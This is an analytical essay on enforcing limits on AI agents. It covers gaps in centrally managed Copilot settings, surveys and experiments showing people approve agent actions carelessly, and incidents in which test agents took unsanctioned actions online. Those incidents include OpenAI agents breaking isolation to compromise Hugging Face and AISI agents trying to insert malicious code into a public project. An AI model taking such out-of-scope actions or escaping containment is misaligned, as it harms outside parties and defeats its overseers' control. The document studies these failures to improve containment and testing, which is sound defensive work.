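Large organisations often set the rules for their programmers' agents centrally. A company that uses GitHub Copilot can write one settings file that lists the permitted plugin marketplaces and overrides users' own settings. Since June 2026, the company has also been able to stop programmers from switching off approval prompts (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). Copilot fetches the file when a user logs in and refreshes it every hour (GitHub, *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available*, 2026).

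This arrangement leaves several gaps. A new rule may take up to an hour to reach a programmer who is already logged in. On 1 July 2026, only the VS Code editor and Copilot's command-line tool enforced the file. GitHub extended enforcement to the Copilot app and cloud agent on 27 July, and GitHub (2026) warned customers that any program outside their policy "is a gap". In September, GitHub added a validator because malformed settings could leave policies unenforced, so a typing error alone could disable a rule.

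An earlier fault affected companies that had left a Copilot policy unconfigured. The policy should have been disabled for the organisations within those companies, but some were able to enable it. GitHub (2025) fixed the fault but, to avoid disrupting service, did not reset policies that organisations had already enabled. Those settings would have stayed wrong unless an administrator changed them.

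These faults show why the default matters. Microsoft's governance toolkit allows calls by default, so a missing policy may go unnoticed for months. If it refused them by default, the developer would find the mistake the same day. The faults all come from one product, so they don't show how common the problem is.

### People who approve without looking

Under many policies, a person decides the hardest cases. The bookkeeper's policy requires approval for any payment above £5,000. This protects the firm only if the bookkeeper examines the payment.

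In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform for paid surveys, in August and September 2026. They received 583 submissions and removed duplicates, suspected bots and implausibly fast responses. They asked how carefully developers reviewed the code their agents wrote, and how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review.

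Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61 per cent) often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did so, and the difference could be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to how carefully someone approves actions. Code review can also miss harmful actions, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

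The 61 per cent is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes anyone who often approves just one type of action without checking it, and some familiar commands don't need a close look. For individual types, the share of developers ranged from 21 per cent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for using the internet and connected tools. The developers were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, and their answers don't show whether any of the approved actions did harm. Even so, about one in five often let an agent read sensitive files without checking the request, which is a serious weakness.

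Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use might otherwise have explained it, by leading people both to hear of more problems and to approve more actions. Only 20 per cent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

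Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve four dangerous types of action, including destructive commands. That may be because they are careful people, or because a diff gives them something concrete to check. If the second explanation is right, developers should make better decisions when an approval request lists the files and accounts an action would affect.

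Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured decisions directly. In this experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

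| Arrangement | Approval requests per person | Out-of-task actions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) |
| A model judge decides which actions need the user's approval | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) |
| The user sets standing rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 148 of 245 (60%) |

The model judge correctly referred all seven actions to the user, but users approved nearly half of them. Even a detector that makes no mistakes can lose much of its value when a person makes the final decision.

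The standing rules did worst because people mostly used them to postpone decisions. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 67 per cent of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. This is a reason to have someone settle the important rules in advance.

Some of these approvals were probably deliberate. Nobody spent real money, and under every arrangement at least 84 per cent of the people asked approved a phone call to the airport that the task did not require but few would mind. Yan also recruited extra participants for the standing rules after the initial random assignment, and the difference between standing rules and the model judge was not statistically reliable. The safest conclusion is that approval is a weak barrier against actions that look helpful, as the fraudulent invoice payment would.

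Software can make matters worse by learning from careless approvals. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat ten quick approvals as a lasting preference.

### Access wider than intended

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

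No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox or tried to. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure the models' full abilities. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, but nothing limited what the agents did online.

Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times, and the other involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI ran 35 times. The Mythos 5 rate of about a fifth is not a reliable estimate of how often it misbehaves in general. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Faulty instructions in some runs also led the agent to believe the challenge had no permitted solution, though agents overstepped even in some runs with adequate instructions.

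The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk and admits that it didn't revisit this quickly enough as models improved. Open access is no longer its standard for such tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

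Access can also be too wide by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth, which took place in January and was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

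A test connection from inside the sandbox would have exposed this misconfiguration before the first run. It would not have helped AISI, which knew the connection was open but misjudged what the agents would do with it.

### When isolation fails

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past controls intended to isolate them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the agents compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were taking part in cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

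Afterwards OpenAI promised stronger isolation, and the changes it announced in August included cutting models off from the internet (Constellation Research, *OpenAI*). But on 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training sandbox. An alert went off after about 12 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

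Anthropic's cases that autumn were milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. A separate Anthropic review, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, found no case in which a model had broken out of the company's own sandbox tooling during recent tests. Models had used configuration mistakes, but without compromising any outside system.

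### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

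OpenAI also built a central system for stopping its models. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models' output also stops if the system itself goes down.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule decides to stop the job. In the September incident, a staff member acknowledged the alert about 15 minutes after the agent first got online. If that person had ordered a halt immediately, the new system would have ended the run within about 16 minutes instead of 162. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take about 96 actions in 16 minutes and 972 in 162. The faster halt would be a large improvement against a long intrusion, but it would not help against a fraudulent payment, which takes only one action.

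Faster detection takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much as the models it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A small firm could not run such a system and would depend on its supplier.

### Narrower access or better detection

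Supporters of fixed boundaries reply that in most of these cases the boundary was missing rather than defeated. AISI's agents could reach the internet without breaking through anything, and a settings file that never loads has no effect. Supporters therefore recommend granting less access and testing that the restrictions work. AISI has come to the same view, and now requires a positive reason for internet access and holds that containment should not depend on a model's compliance.

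This reply is convincing for unenforced settings and excessive access. A filter would not solve the problem of unenforced settings, because someone has to configure it and switch it on too. It would not solve careless approval either, since Yan's participants approved actions that a model had correctly flagged.

The reply is weaker for the Hugging Face break-in and the September incident, where agents got past existing controls. Narrower access would still have limited what the agents could reach afterwards, but OpenAI believed it had already cut them off. Any sandbox has a trusted base, and a more capable agent may find flaws there that its designers missed.

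None of these incidents is a fair test of filters, because the testers had disabled or reduced the models' usual safeguards. Filters might have prevented some of the actions. OpenAI and Anthropic evidently think detection is worth having, since both added more of it along with tighter isolation.

But some of this detection is easier than filtering incoming text. If a sandbox should have no internet access, any outside connection is a sign of failure, regardless of what the agent was reading or whether its purpose was innocent. Ordinary code can check for that with few false alarms. Deciding whether a sentence in an invoice is an attack is much harder. The incidents therefore support using detection to find out when a boundary has failed, but give little reason to use it in place of a boundary.

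AISI wants realistic tests, but narrower access can make them less realistic because a coding agent often has to download software. AISI is building controls that permit particular connections rather than all or none, and someone will have to keep these controls up to date.

### Measuring whether a boundary holds

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it, ideally with a structured argument based on evidence. For a boundary, the best evidence would come from tests repeated throughout its use:

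| Possible failure | Regular test | Results to publish |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is not in force | Send a harmless forbidden call from every program and machine | Share refused, and how long a new rule takes to reach them all |
| People approve carelessly | Mix simulated requests that deserve refusal into the real ones | Share refused, and share of genuine requests refused by mistake |
| Access is too wide | Try destinations the task does not need, and compare permitted access with access used | Unneeded destinations that the agent could reach |
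| Isolation fails | Have a strong agent try to get out of a contained copy of the system | Attempts, escapes, and the time taken to detect and stop each one |

Tests need to vary the program, the route and the type of action, because repeating one forbidden call a thousand times on the same machine would prove little. They also need to run again after every update. If 1,000 varied tests are a random sample of the ways the system is used, and every forbidden action is blocked, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent. That estimate would not apply to an attacker who searches for an untested route, so the escape attempts need skilled people and the strongest available models.

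A boundary that holds should block every forbidden call on every supported program, and its alarms should go off each time testers deliberately open a gap. Testers should also measure the time from the first forbidden connection to the halt, because measuring only from the decision to intervene leaves out the slowest part.

Human approval is harder to measure in a small organisation. If the bookkeeper received one simulated fraudulent payment request a month and refused all 12 in a year, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 22 per cent. The agent's vendor could get a better estimate by combining results from many firms. The supplier list is much easier to test. Each month, and after every software update, the firm can try to pay one penny to an account of its own that is not on the list, and check that the money does not arrive.
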